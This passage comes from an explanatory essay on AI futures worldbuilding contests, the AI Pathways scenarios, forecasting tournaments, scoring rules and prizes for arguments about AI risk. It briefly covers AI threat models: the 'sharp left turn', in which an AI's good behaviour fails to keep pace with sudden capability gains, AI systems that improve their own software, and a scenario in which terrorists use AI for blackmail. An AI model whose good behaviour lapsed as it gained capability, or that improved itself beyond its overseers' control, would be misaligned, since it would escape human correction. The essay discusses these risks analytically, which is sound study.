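| Major crisis overcome, and how | None |
| Why the future is desirable | None |
| Self-critique | None |

The summary does not include the steps for 2030 and 2033. An entrant who copied only the summary into the submission form would leave out her path, unless the form had a separate question about it. The judges could hardly assess "ambition grounded in reality" without a path. The organizers could easily have added a $1,000 prize for the best one.

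A prize for the best self-critique might have helped too. When asked to critique their own scenarios, entrants who want to win have a reason to admit only a small flaw they have already fixed, as job applicants do when asked about their greatest weakness. Candour is not one of the four judging criteria, though a judge who dislikes naivety may still reward it.

### "The Dawn of the Living Council"

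One world in the gallery opens, "By 2035, centralized corporate tech networks have failed." In this world, advanced open-source AI, which anyone may download, run and change, has replaced them. This end state is good for trying out the worksheet because it is specific and very different from the present. The steps below are an illustration, not the entrant's own.

If open-source AI runs most services in 2035, hospitals, banks and schools must have been moving to it by about 2033, since large organisations change their computer systems slowly. They would only move to something at least as reliable as what they had. So open-source AI must already be nearly good enough by 2030, and somebody must have paid to train it.

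The writer also has to decide why the corporate networks failed. If the companies went bankrupt, their creditors would have sold the data centres, most likely to other companies. If governments broke the companies up, the result would have been more companies, each of them smaller. If customers left, they needed somewhere to go, so the open-source alternative must already have existed. Only the last of these causes leads to the world in the opening sentence without further explanation.

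The weakest step therefore comes before 2030, when someone has to pay for AI that can compete with the companies' products while the companies are still rich and can cut their prices. A group of governments might fund it to avoid depending on foreign suppliers, but the writer would have to say which governments, and why they didn't give the contract to a company at home.

The failure itself makes it harder to make the scenario hopeful, because if the networks collapsed suddenly, the payments and hospital records that depend on them would go down too. This could serve as the "major crisis overcome", but then the entry needs to cover what happened to the people who were in hospital that week.

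In the self-critique, the writer could admit that the companies' failure is too convenient and revise the plan so that they survive. In the revised world, public services in several countries run on open-source AI by 2035, and companies still serve most other customers. This scenario is less dramatic, but a reader can see how it could come about.

### "Cities of Orare" and the earlier round

Existential Hope had previously run a worldbuilding challenge set in 2045. "Cities of Orare" won first place, and the Foresight Institute summarises it in its podcast series *Existential Hope Worldbuilding*. In this scenario, AI-assisted prediction markets called Orare spread across Africa and then more widely, and governments use them to make policy and distribute wealth. Decision-making becomes more democratic and less centralised, and health and incomes improve greatly.

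The path has at least three steps: the markets have to forecast well, governments have to act on the forecasts, and the resulting policies have to work. The second step is clearly a weak point, since Wagner, who used prediction markets in his entry to the 2022 contest, admitted that easy adoption was a long shot. Another problem lies between the first and third steps, and it would remain even if every government adopted the markets.

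To choose a policy, a government needs to know what the policy would cause. The obvious market is a conditional one, in which traders bet separately on what will happen if the government adopts the policy and if it doesn't. Suppose a fertiliser subsidy has no effect. Incomes grow by 6% in years with good harvests and by 1% in years with bad ones, and each kind of year is equally common. The government can better afford the subsidy in good years, so it adopts the subsidy in 80% of good years and 20% of bad ones.

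Traders who know this will expect growth of 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 1%, or 5%, in years with the subsidy, and 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1%, or 2%, in years without it. Both forecasts are correct, but a minister who compares them will conclude that a useless subsidy adds three percentage points to growth. A government can avoid this mistake by sometimes choosing at random whether to adopt a policy, and having traders bet only on those cases. This would make a good scene in a scenario, because someone would have to explain to voters why the subsidy was decided at random.

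Second place in the same round went to "Rising Choir", in which advanced AI and robots are "seamlessly integrated into everyday life" by 2045, according to the Foresight Institute's episode on that world. The 2035 frame has almost the opposite mood, with jobs disrupted and support arriving late. The nearer date probably explains some of this. A writer who sets her world in 2045 can place the disruption in the 2030s and describe what came afterwards, whereas in 2035 people may still be living through it. But the date isn't the whole explanation, because Existential Hope also wrote the disruption into its brief.

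The nearer date also leaves a world less time for politics. A country that elects its government every five years will hold one or two national elections between the 2026 deadline and the end of 2035, and about four by the end of 2045. That leaves few elections by 2035 in which voters who dislike government by prediction market could reject it, or its supporters could win them over. "Cities of Orare" needs many countries to go through this process.

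It would have to be smaller to fit a 2035 scenario. A single country's health ministry might run markets on vaccination rates, publish the prices before it sets its budget, and choose a few districts at random so that the forecasts measure the effects of its programmes. In 2033 parliament might vote on whether to let a second ministry try.

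## AI Pathways: two 2035 scenarios turned into forecasting questions

Existential Hope published two scenarios of its own that run to 2035, nine months before it asked beginners to imagine that year. They appear in the Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, which came out in August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. In the Tool AI scenario, people build powerful AI but keep it controllable and often narrow in scope. In the d/acc (decentralised, democratic, defensive acceleration) scenario, people speed up technologies that protect them and spread power among many groups.

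Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both scenarios, interviewing experts and revising the drafts over several rounds of feedback. The Foresight Institute names 13 contributors to each scenario, with nobody on both lists. The economist Anton Korinek and researchers from Google, DeepMind and Anthropic contributed to Tool AI. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and coined the term d/acc, contributed to the d/acc scenario. Two of the contributors work at the Foresight Institute. Two more, Aguirre and Deger Turan, have roles at Metaculus, which hosted the forecasting questions. Experts like these can catch technical mistakes, but they are less likely to catch assumptions they share with the people who chose them.

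Each scenario is designed to be plausible "given specific conditions", and the Foresight Institute called the scenarios "not predictions or endorsements" on LessWrong. The conditions are therefore the first thing to check.

### Tool AI

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps without waiting for a person to approve each one. In the Tool AI scenario, people limit this independence and still get many of the benefits that others expect from AGI. For example, a narrow system might predict which molecules will bind to a protein, and a chemist would decide which ones to make. This work doesn't require AGI. RAND, an American research organisation, models a similar "Tool World", in which AI only assists people, and an "Agent World", in which AI does tasks at least as well as people and can copy itself. RAND treats these as extremes, so a real economy could fall between them.

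However, agents can be cheaper than AI systems whose decisions need human approval. If a worker on $40 an hour spends three minutes approving each decision, each approval costs $2, and a firm that makes a million decisions a year could save $2 million by dropping the approvals. Its competitors would have to do the same or charge more.

Aguirre discusses several ways to change this in the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)*, including legal liability, limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation. Liability is the easiest to put into numbers. If one unapproved decision in 20,000 causes $50,000 of damage that the worker would have prevented, the expected damage is $2.50 per decision. A firm will keep the worker if it has to pay for that damage, but not if someone else does. Liability only works for harms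 that a court can trace and a firm can afford to pay for.

The Tool AI scenario also has to include a way to share the gains, because a tool can still reduce the number of workers a firm wants. Petrini and Erkers include national and regional funds that own shares in AI infrastructure, robots and automated factories, and pay dividends to citizens. Denkenberger, a commenter on the project's launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought this was very important, since people without wages could keep some income and influence by owning capital. But paying $1,000 a year to 250 million adults from a 4% return would take about $6.25 trillion in assets. A scenario with such a fund by 2035 has to include the taxes or share transfers that built it.

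AI Pathways acknowledges that poverty would still be a problem. Denkenberger was more hopeful. He expected automation of knowledge work to increase demand for physical work and lift most people out of poverty, at least until robots could do that work too. Whether that happens depends on where the physical work is and who can do it, since a 58-year-old accountant who is laid off may not be able to become a roofer.

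### d/acc

The d/acc scenario is easier to picture because much of it is equipment. Communities own solar panels and batteries. They sell electricity to the national grid when prices are high and are paid to help keep the grid stable. If it fails, they disconnect and supply themselves. Some also have local container farms and seed co-operatives, which supplement large farms. Scientists divide their time between universities, prediction markets, open-source projects and business, so no single institution controls their careers.

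Communities in the scenario have a practical reason to take part. The most successful energy projects sell useful services to the grid, and the income pays for their construction. That is more believable than a world in which millions of people buy batteries because they believe in decentralisation, and Denkenberger agreed with this part.

He doubted some of the rest. He wrote that batteries were prohibitively expensive for storing days' worth of electricity, and that cheaper options, such as pumped hydropower, worked at a large scale. He considered container farms under artificial light inefficient. Small nuclear reactors, in his view, might make sense in isolated parts of Alaska that ship in diesel, but would struggle to compete with ordinary grid power. He also thought most scientists would rather specialise than pursue four careers at once.

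Storage is a serious problem for the scenario. A house that uses 30 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day needs 5 to get through a four-hour blackout and 90 to get through a three-day one. If batteries cost $500 per kilowatt-hour, that means spending $2,500 or $45,000. Selling stored electricity during the evening peak also earns a community money but leaves it without that electricity if the grid fails at nine o'clock. AI Pathways acknowledges that rich communities can afford several days of backup and poor ones can't. Government-funded shared storage could reduce this inequality, but it would make the system less decentralised.

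Erkers discussed combining the two scenarios in the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025). Both emphasize safety and human control, but keeping AI a tool requires someone who can stop people from building agents that are too capable, perhaps by limiting access to the most powerful models or chips. That would be harder in a d/acc world, where power is spread out and many groups would want to run and modify their own AI. A writer who combined the scenarios would have to explain who enforces the limit and what stops that body from becoming the central power that d/acc is meant to avoid.

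### Whether Tool AI can last

Participants in the launch discussion mainly disagreed about how long people would want to live with Tool AI. Petrini and Erkers had reported that nearly every expert they interviewed preferred such a future, "at least for the near term". Denkenberger found this surprising because a ban on AI agents had received little support in a survey he ran on LessWrong, and only one vote out of 39 in another on the Effective Altruism Forum. He noted that his question implied a permanent ban, and that a temporary one might have received more support.

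In a reply on 20 August 2025, elteerkers largely agreed that this applied to the project. The experts, elteerkers wrote, had seen Tool AI as a great solution but mostly an interim one, and might have reacted very differently to a future "locked in forever". People seemed to like it because it left open the option of developing AGI later, once society had adapted to Tool AI and set up better ways to handle something more powerful.

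This answer makes the experts' preference easier to understand, but if Tool AI is a stage, the scenario has to show what ends it. Waiting keeps options open only if nobody builds AGI in the meantime, and preventing that is likely to get harder as chips and training methods improve. If training the first AGI would cost $10 billion in 2027 and the cost halved every year, it would cost about $39 million by 2035. A government that had to watch a handful of companies in 2027 would then have to watch thousands of organisations, some of them abroad. So a scenario in which Tool AI lasts until 2035 is plausible only if enforcement improves over the same years, and a hopeful version would also show people using the time to prepare.

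The experts' preference is also weak evidence of what will happen, because a person can want Tool AI and still expect companies to build agents. Finding out what people expect requires asking them for probabilities.

### From a milestone to a question

The Foresight Institute and Metaculus turned key milestones from both scenarios into forecasting questions. A milestone in a story can be vague, but a forecasting question needs resolution terms that set out what counts as a yes, by what date, and according to whom.

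The dividend funds show how much these terms matter. A first attempt at a question (invented here, like the second one below) might be "Will an American state pay its residents a dividend from a fund that owns shares in AI companies by the end of 2030?" Alaska more or less does this already. Its Permanent Fund, built from oil money, owns shares in many companies, including large technology firms, and helps pay for a yearly dividend to residents. A forecaster who knew this would answer 99%, and nobody would learn anything about Tool AI from the forecast.

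A stricter version, also a fair reading of the milestone, might require a fund's annual report to show that at least half its assets are in companies that make AI, chips or robots, and that it paid every adult resident at least $500 in one year. Most forecasters would probably put the chance of this far below 50%.

Some parts of a scenario are hard to turn into forecasting questions. The Tool AI scenario is about systems that speed up progress "without replacing human judgment", but it is unclear whether a doctor who approves 300 AI diagnoses a day is using her judgment. A question writer can ask whether the law requires her signature, which is easier to check but less important.

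A low probability can also mean that an outcome is unlikely even within the scenario, or only that something it depends on is unlikely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that governments pass the laws that Tool AI depends on. If they do, there is a 70% chance of a large dividend fund by 2035, and otherwise a 3% chance. The overall chance is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.03, or about 10%. A reader who saw only that 10% might conclude that the fund was an unrealistic part of the scenario, but the fund is likely if the laws pass, and the laws are the unlikely part. Forecasters can separate the two cases by giving conditional probabilities.

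### The 2023 workshop

Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute had tried this two years earlier, at a two-day workshop also called AI Pathways. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports that about 20 forecasters and specialists took part. The organisers first wrote four scenarios for 2030 that differed in how fast AI advanced and whether companies and countries cooperated. Specialists then listed developments that would push the world towards each scenario and ranked them by importance. The organisers matched the top twenty or so with possible policies and wrote questions about both.

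| Event | Median forecast in May 2023 |
|---|---|
| Restrictions on computing capacity by 2027 | 15% |
| Required reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% |
| Compulsory updates that track how people use AI chips, by 2028 | 7% |
| A US–China treaty on mutual transparency over large training runs by 2030 | 16% |
| Three of the largest AI labs jointly promise to constrain development or deployment before 2027 | 50% |
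| A "moderate" AI catastrophe by 2030 | 80% |
| AI kills more than 10% of the world's people by 2030 | 2% |

If governments had to enforce a Tool AI world, they would need measures much like the first four, and participants thought each of those unlikely. These forecasts came before the 2025 scenarios and were not about them, so they are only indirect evidence. Only five or six participants answered each question on average, and Aldred warns readers not to treat the numbers as authoritative. Two of the estimates are also hard to reconcile. The median estimate was that four developers would be at the forefront when transformative AI arrived, with an upper quartile of seven. Yet participants also gave a 51% chance that more than ten would be at the forefront in 2030, even without restrictions on computing. Different people may have answered the two questions, or participants may have had different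 dates in mind.

The 80% is less alarming than it looks, and a scenario writer who took only the number would badly misunderstand it. The question defined a moderate catastrophe as any disaster, or series of disasters within 30 days, that led a senior official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern in public, even if nobody died.

The reporting forecast was soon tested when President Biden signed an order in October 2023 that required developers to report very large training runs to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Whether a rule that lasted 15 months counts as "implemented" depends on the question's exact terms. If it does, participants had given only a 15% chance to something that happened within six months. The episode shows how quickly a political obstacle in a scenario can disappear and come back, but one such surprise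 doesn't prove the forecasting was bad, since about one in seven events with a 15% probability should happen.

Some of the conditional forecasts were about AI systems that improve the software around them by calling themselves repeatedly through an API, the interface that lets one program use another. Participants put the chance of such self-improvement at 90% without restrictions on this kind of access and 67% with them. But they put the chance of restrictions by 2027 at only 7%. If the restrictions caused the whole difference, a campaign that raised the chance of restrictions from 7% to 17% would reduce the chance of self-improvement by 2.3 percentage points.

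That assumption is doubtful, for the same reason that the useless fertiliser subsidy looked good to traders in the previous section's example. Governments might restrict access only after self-improvement had begun to look likely, in which case the restrictions would do more good than the difference suggests. Or governments might restrict access in a world that was more cautious in general, in which case the restrictions would do less good than the difference suggests.

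One of the workshop's four scenarios, "The Pause Perdures", is close to Tool AI. By 2030 people use AI for many things, but no system is much more capable than GPT-4, the leading model when the workshop took place, because society has chosen a limit and enforces it. In the participants' explanation of how this happened, terrorists use AI in 2026 to blackmail politicians in several countries with real and faked material. The scandal leads to suicides and an assassination, and alarmed governments then agree to limit training runs. China resists at first, but joins because the treaty gives it access to AI chips.

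The forecasts fit this story. Participants gave US restrictions on computing by 2025 a 30% chance if a moderate catastrophe came first and a 10% chance otherwise. This makes a hopeful scenario about Tool AI harder to write, because the writer has to either include a disaster that persuades governments to act, which makes the world less pleasant, or find another reason for them to act, which participants thought less likely.

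### How scoring rewards honesty

Forecasters call the squared-difference rule from the first section the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. To see why this proper scoring rule rewards honesty, suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but writes q. Her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right depends only on her belief, so she can't change it. The second term is her penalty for writing something else, and it is zero only when q equals p. Since a lower Brier score is better, she should write what she believes.

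The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Again, lower is better. Someone who gave 80% to an event that happened scores 0.22, and someone who gave it 5% scores 3.00.

The table below shows the expected scores of a forecaster who believes the stricter dividend question has a 20% chance of resolving yes. The last column uses an improper scoring rule, which penalises her by the absolute difference between her forecast and the outcome.

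| What she writes | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.200 | infinite | 0.200 |
| 5% | 0.183 | 0.640 | 0.230 |
| 20% | 0.160 | 0.500 | 0.320 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.500 |

She does best by answering 20% under both proper rules, but 0% under the plain difference. An organiser who used the plain difference would therefore collect many answers that overstate the forecasters' certainty.

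The two proper rules differ most on events that a forecaster thinks nearly impossible. If such an event happens, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.980 and a forecast of 0.1% gets 0.998, which is hardly worse. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. This makes the logarithmic rule more useful for rare disasters, where the difference between one in a hundred and one in a thousand matters. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithmic rule.

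### What happens when only the winner gets paid

A proper scoring rule encourages a forecaster to be honest if she wants the best expected score. If only first place wins a prize, she aims to beat everyone else rather than to maximize that score.

If ten forecasters all believe that the dividend question has a 20% chance of a yes, and all write 20%, they tie, and each has a 10% chance of winning the prize in a random draw. If one of them writes 19% instead, she scores slightly better than the others when the answer is no, so she has an 80% chance of winning. The others can see this too, so one goes down to 18%, another to 17%, and soon most of them are at zero. Once nine people are at zero, each has less than a 9% chance of winning, so the tenth does better by writing 100%, which wins the whole prize if the answer is yes.

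The forecasters stop changing their answers when eight of them write 0% and two write 100%. Each then has a 10% chance of winning (80% split among eight, or 20% split between two), so nobody can improve their chance by switching. But none of them has written what they believe, and the winner will have claimed certainty without good reason.

In 2007 Lichtendahl and Winkler analysed this problem more generally and found that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate her probabilities towards zero or one. Readers who take the forecasts at face value may conclude that the forecasters are overconfident, when they are responding to the prize. More questions make the effect less crude, but an entrant who expects to finish fifth with honest answers may still prefer bold ones that could put her first or last.

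Witkowski and his co-authors later proposed awarding the prize partly by lottery. In one of their designs, each question is worth one point, and all ten forecasters start with a 10% chance of getting it. The organiser measures each person's accuracy as one minus her Brier score, subtracts the average accuracy of the others, and adds a tenth of the result to her chance. The person with the most points at the end wins. Suppose all ten believe the chance of a yes is 20%, but only nine write 20% and the tenth writes 0%. Her chance of the point rises to 10.4% if the answer is no and falls to 6.4% if it is yes. By her own forecast that averages 9.6%, less than the 10% she would have had by writing what she believed.

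This design guarantees honest forecasts only if learning the answer to one question wouldn't change a forecaster's view of another, but a treaty between the US and China would change most people's views on several of the AI questions. Another design, by Witkowski and his co-authors, avoids this problem by holding one lottery for the whole tournament. Both designs leave a lot to luck. If one of ten forecasters is more accurate than the others by 0.05 on average, her chance of each point is only 10.5%, and she would need many thousands of questions to count on winning. Organisers who can afford it would do better to drop the single prize and pay everyone according to their score.

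### Paying for comments

No scoring rule lets organisers pay forecasters for accuracy about 2035 before the outcome is known. At a 5% rate of return, $1,000 promised in late 2025 for payment ten years later is worth about $610 when promised, and the forecaster also has to trust that the organiser will still exist. The same problem arose in Metaculus' 2020 tournament *Forecasting AI Progress*, where each round included questions that resolved only after the organisers had judged the round and paid the prizes, usually because those questions covered more than two years. Reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what other forecasters will answer, gives results sooner, but it rewards agreement with those forecasters.

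The Foresight Institute offered $5,000 for comments on the Metaculus questions based on the 2025 scenarios, to be shared among the eight people whose comments showed the most insight. The competition ended in November 2025, but the questions stay open for forecasts until 2030.

The organisers were paying for reasons, which can be more useful to a scenario writer than an accurate probability. If forecasters give community microgrids an 8% chance, the writer knows that something is wrong but not what to change. If someone explains that three days of battery storage costs too much, the writer can revise the scenario to have shorter blackouts or cheaper storage. elteerkers asked Denkenberger to repeat some of his points on Metaculus, where he could compete for the money.

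The prize's weakness is that it doesn't penalize commenters for being wrong. Someone who argues elegantly for 90% can win the same $625 whether or not the event happens, and judges in 2025 couldn't know which it would be. The prize also gives no one a reason to revise a forecast in 2028. The Foresight Institute could have kept half the money until 2031, when some of the questions should have answers, and paid it to the people whose comments had proved most accurate. But the winners would have had to wait more than five years for about $300 each.

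## Prizes for arguments and forecasts about AI

The $5,000 offered for comments about AI Pathways was far less than the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had offered three years earlier. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) promised up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change the fund's beliefs about AI. Those beliefs helped decide where hundreds of millions of dollars would go.

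### A price list for changing a funder's mind

The fund stated three probabilities and what it would pay to move them.

| Claim | Fund's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humans lose control of it and go extinct or lose most of their future potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
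| AGI arrives by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

The probabilities were Nick Beckstead's own, and he considered them fair betting odds. The fund wanted large changes because they would have clearer consequences for its grants. It also promised smaller prizes for essays that did not cross any threshold, including $200,000 for the best critique of its position.

Entrants might have doubted that people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake. The fund therefore planned a second panel, made up of superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts), which could recommend awards for entrants the fund had passed over.

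FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, before anyone could find out whether the prizes would work. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

The Future Fund had to state its beliefs in advance, and awarding a large prize would have committed it to saying they had changed. Worldbuilding contests don't require this of judges, who can admire an entry without changing their minds.

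A prize that pays for changing a judge's mind also rewards one-sided essays. Suppose an entrant knows eight independent considerations about whether AGI will arrive by 2043, four that each double the odds and four that each halve them. An essay that includes all eight leaves the judge at 20%, where she started. An essay that includes only the first four multiplies her odds by 16, from 1 to 4 to 4 to 1, which is 80%. The one-sided essay wins $1.5 million, even though the balanced one is more honest.

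The fund said it liked essays that treated opposing views charitably, but it didn't require this. Its better protection against one-sided essays was probably that most entries would appear on public forums, where critics could add missing considerations.

### Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest

Beckstead advised the stranded entrants to submit their work to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy (2023) offered much less money, $225,000 in total, with two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. Essays had to address one of two questions:

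1. What is the probability that AGI is developed by 1 January 2043?
2. If AGI is developed by 2070, what is the probability that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe because it loses control of an AGI system?

Judging had three rounds. A screening panel first read every essay without knowing who wrote it and removed any that were not good-faith entries. Judges then chose at least 24 finalists, and picked the six winners from those. In the last two rounds, judges gave 67% of the weight to how far an essay uncovered considerations that changed their beliefs about when AGI would arrive or how dangerous it might be, and 33% to how well it clarified the concepts behind those beliefs.

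An essay could change when a judge expects AGI to arrive without changing her probability that it arrives by 2043. Two judges might both put that probability at 30%, but one who places nearly all of it before 2030 has a reason to spend money now. An essay that moved a judge from one view to the other would matter a great deal to a grant-maker, but it would have counted as no change under the Future Fund's thresholds.

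The result still depended on each judge's initial estimates. Open Philanthropy kept the panel anonymous so that entrants couldn't write for one person, but it published the range of the panel's estimates, which was about 10% to 45% on the first question and 5% to 50% on the second. A completely convincing essay for 10% on the first question would lower the highest panellist's estimate by 35 percentage points. It wouldn't change the lowest panellist's estimate, and she might reasonably feel that she had learned nothing from it.

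### Two winning arguments

Schukraft's (2023) *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reports that the contest received 135 submissions. The economists Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won a first prize for arguing that investors in financial markets do not expect advanced AI, safe or unsafe, within 30 years.

Their argument uses interest rates. In a standard textbook formula, the real interest rate is r = ρ + θg, where ρ measures people's impatience, g is the growth rate they expect, and θ is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and growth at 2%, the rate is 3%. If people expected AI to raise growth to 10%, they would have less reason to save, because they would be rich in the future anyway, and the rate would be 11%. If they instead expected a 5% chance of extinction each year, they would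 also have less reason to save. That 5% adds to ρ, so the rate would be 8%. Long-term real rates in early 2023 were far below both figures.

The argument is neat because it covers both the hopeful and the disastrous case. But it shows what markets expect, so a reader who thinks bond traders had barely considered AI can accept all of it without changing her own forecast.

Quintin Pope won the other first prize for an essay about the "sharp left turn", a feared moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly leap ahead and its good behaviour fails to keep up. People who fear this often point out that human abilities grew explosively within a few thousand years, and that humans stopped pursuing what evolution had selected them for. Pope replied that the leap came from culture, which let each generation inherit knowledge as well as genes. Before that, nearly everything an animal learned died with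 it. AI training already passes on what earlier systems and people have learned, so he saw no similar bottleneck to remove. His essay removes one reason to expect a sudden leap, but it doesn't address others, such as AI that improves its own software.

Schukraft wrote that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays and sometimes liked a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. He could also easily imagine a different panel reasonably choosing different winners. Several of the winning titles are sceptical about AI risk, which led some readers to ask whether Open Philanthropy had become less worried. An organiser told them that the winners together had not changed the judges' views very much. This is a little awkward because the contest gave two-thirds of the weight to changing those views, but it may be normal when judges have already read most of the arguments.

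### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Alongside the contest, Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better forecasts. The award was for a tournament that Schukraft called the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, but it had since recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research.

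The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in AI, biological threats, nuclear war and related subjects. They first forecast alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. The organisers then mixed the teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's arguments and could revise its forecasts again.

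According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the prize money was for persuading others with good arguments, predicting intermediate steps such as a small pandemic, or guessing what other participants would forecast. The tournament rewarded these skills because nobody could collect on a correct forecast of extinction, as with the bets on the end of civilisation in Bostrom's story.

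### Guessing other people's guesses

The organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030, which meant that participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the experts and the superforecasters.

Suppose Ann and Bob forecast the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Ann predicts that the experts' median forecast will be 10% and the superforecasters' 3%. Bob predicts 12% and 9%. The medians turn out to be 12% and 2%. If the organiser adds up the squared errors in percentage points, Ann scores 4 + 1 = 5 and Bob scores 0 + 49 = 49, so Ann wins with the lower score.

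*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* argues for this method. If Ann knows that the other forecasters are skilled and are trying to find the right answer, the evidence is her best guide to what they will say, so she has a reason to study it. But if everybody expects everybody else to say 1%, they can all write 1% and collect the money, even if the evidence supports 20%. Ann's own forecast also has no effect on her reciprocal score, so she could believe that the chance is 40% and still win by predicting her colleagues' forecasts well.

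Participants with higher reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other people's forecasts, gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction. This might suggest that the better forecasters were less worried, but Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute point out another explanation. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

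### The gap that debate didn't close

The AI experts and the superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. The table gives each group's median forecast. A catastrophe here means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people survive.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
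| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions, and they may not have been typical. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 51% of experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Among experts in all subjects, 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

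Disagreement about when AGI would arrive did not explain most of the gap between superforecasters and experts. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 6%.

Four months of argument, with money for persuading people, barely changed this. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this result would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence impartially, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, on questions whose outcomes could not embarrass them for decades. In support of the second explanation, participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated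 how worried other people were.

Some participants had more ordinary explanations. One wrote under the institute's announcement that they had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another doubted that such complicated subjects could be discussed well in comment threads and had wanted to set up calls. A better-run debate might have persuaded more people.

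The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. The worried group gave an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance, and the sceptical group gave it 0.12%. They looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. This is a more modest aim than agreement, but it gives people who disagree something specific to watch.

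The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than the choice of forecasters. When the institute asked members of the public to estimate the risk of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of as a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. One of its employees thought the wording would sway experts and superforecasters less, but the tournament did not test this.

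### How the short-range forecasts fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. AI had progressed much faster than participants expected, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The next table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
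|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same improvements in AI lay behind all four outcomes, so together they are closer to one surprise than to four. This makes them weaker evidence that the experts understood AI and should be trusted about catastrophe too than they would be if they were independent. In that case, the experts' forecasts would have made the whole set about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' did.

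The experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about green technology, but here their forecasts were less accurate. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Perhaps the experts expected rapid progress in everything.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The median of many forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. The institute also found no reliable link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk. The superforecasters' mistake about the speed of AI explains little of the gap, because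 their median estimate of the chance of extinction rose only from about 0.2% to 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070.

The XPT produced claims that were easier to check than those from a worldbuilding contest, and a large error in them became clear within three years. But it produced much less about how people might avoid a catastrophe. A participant who gave extinction a 0.38% chance had no reason to describe the other 99.62%, which includes both a prosperous world and one in which AI has impoverished half the population.

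### Asking what to do

In 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced $20,000 in prizes in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*. Entrants could win $10,000, $6,000 or $4,000 for answering one of four questions in up to 1,000 words. They could explain why AI progress had not slowed down as some people expected, or how AI companies would ever make a profit. Alternatively, they could say what they would do if they ran the OpenAI Foundation, whose stake in OpenAI was worth $180 billion, or if they led a country such as India or Nigeria that has no part in producing AI.

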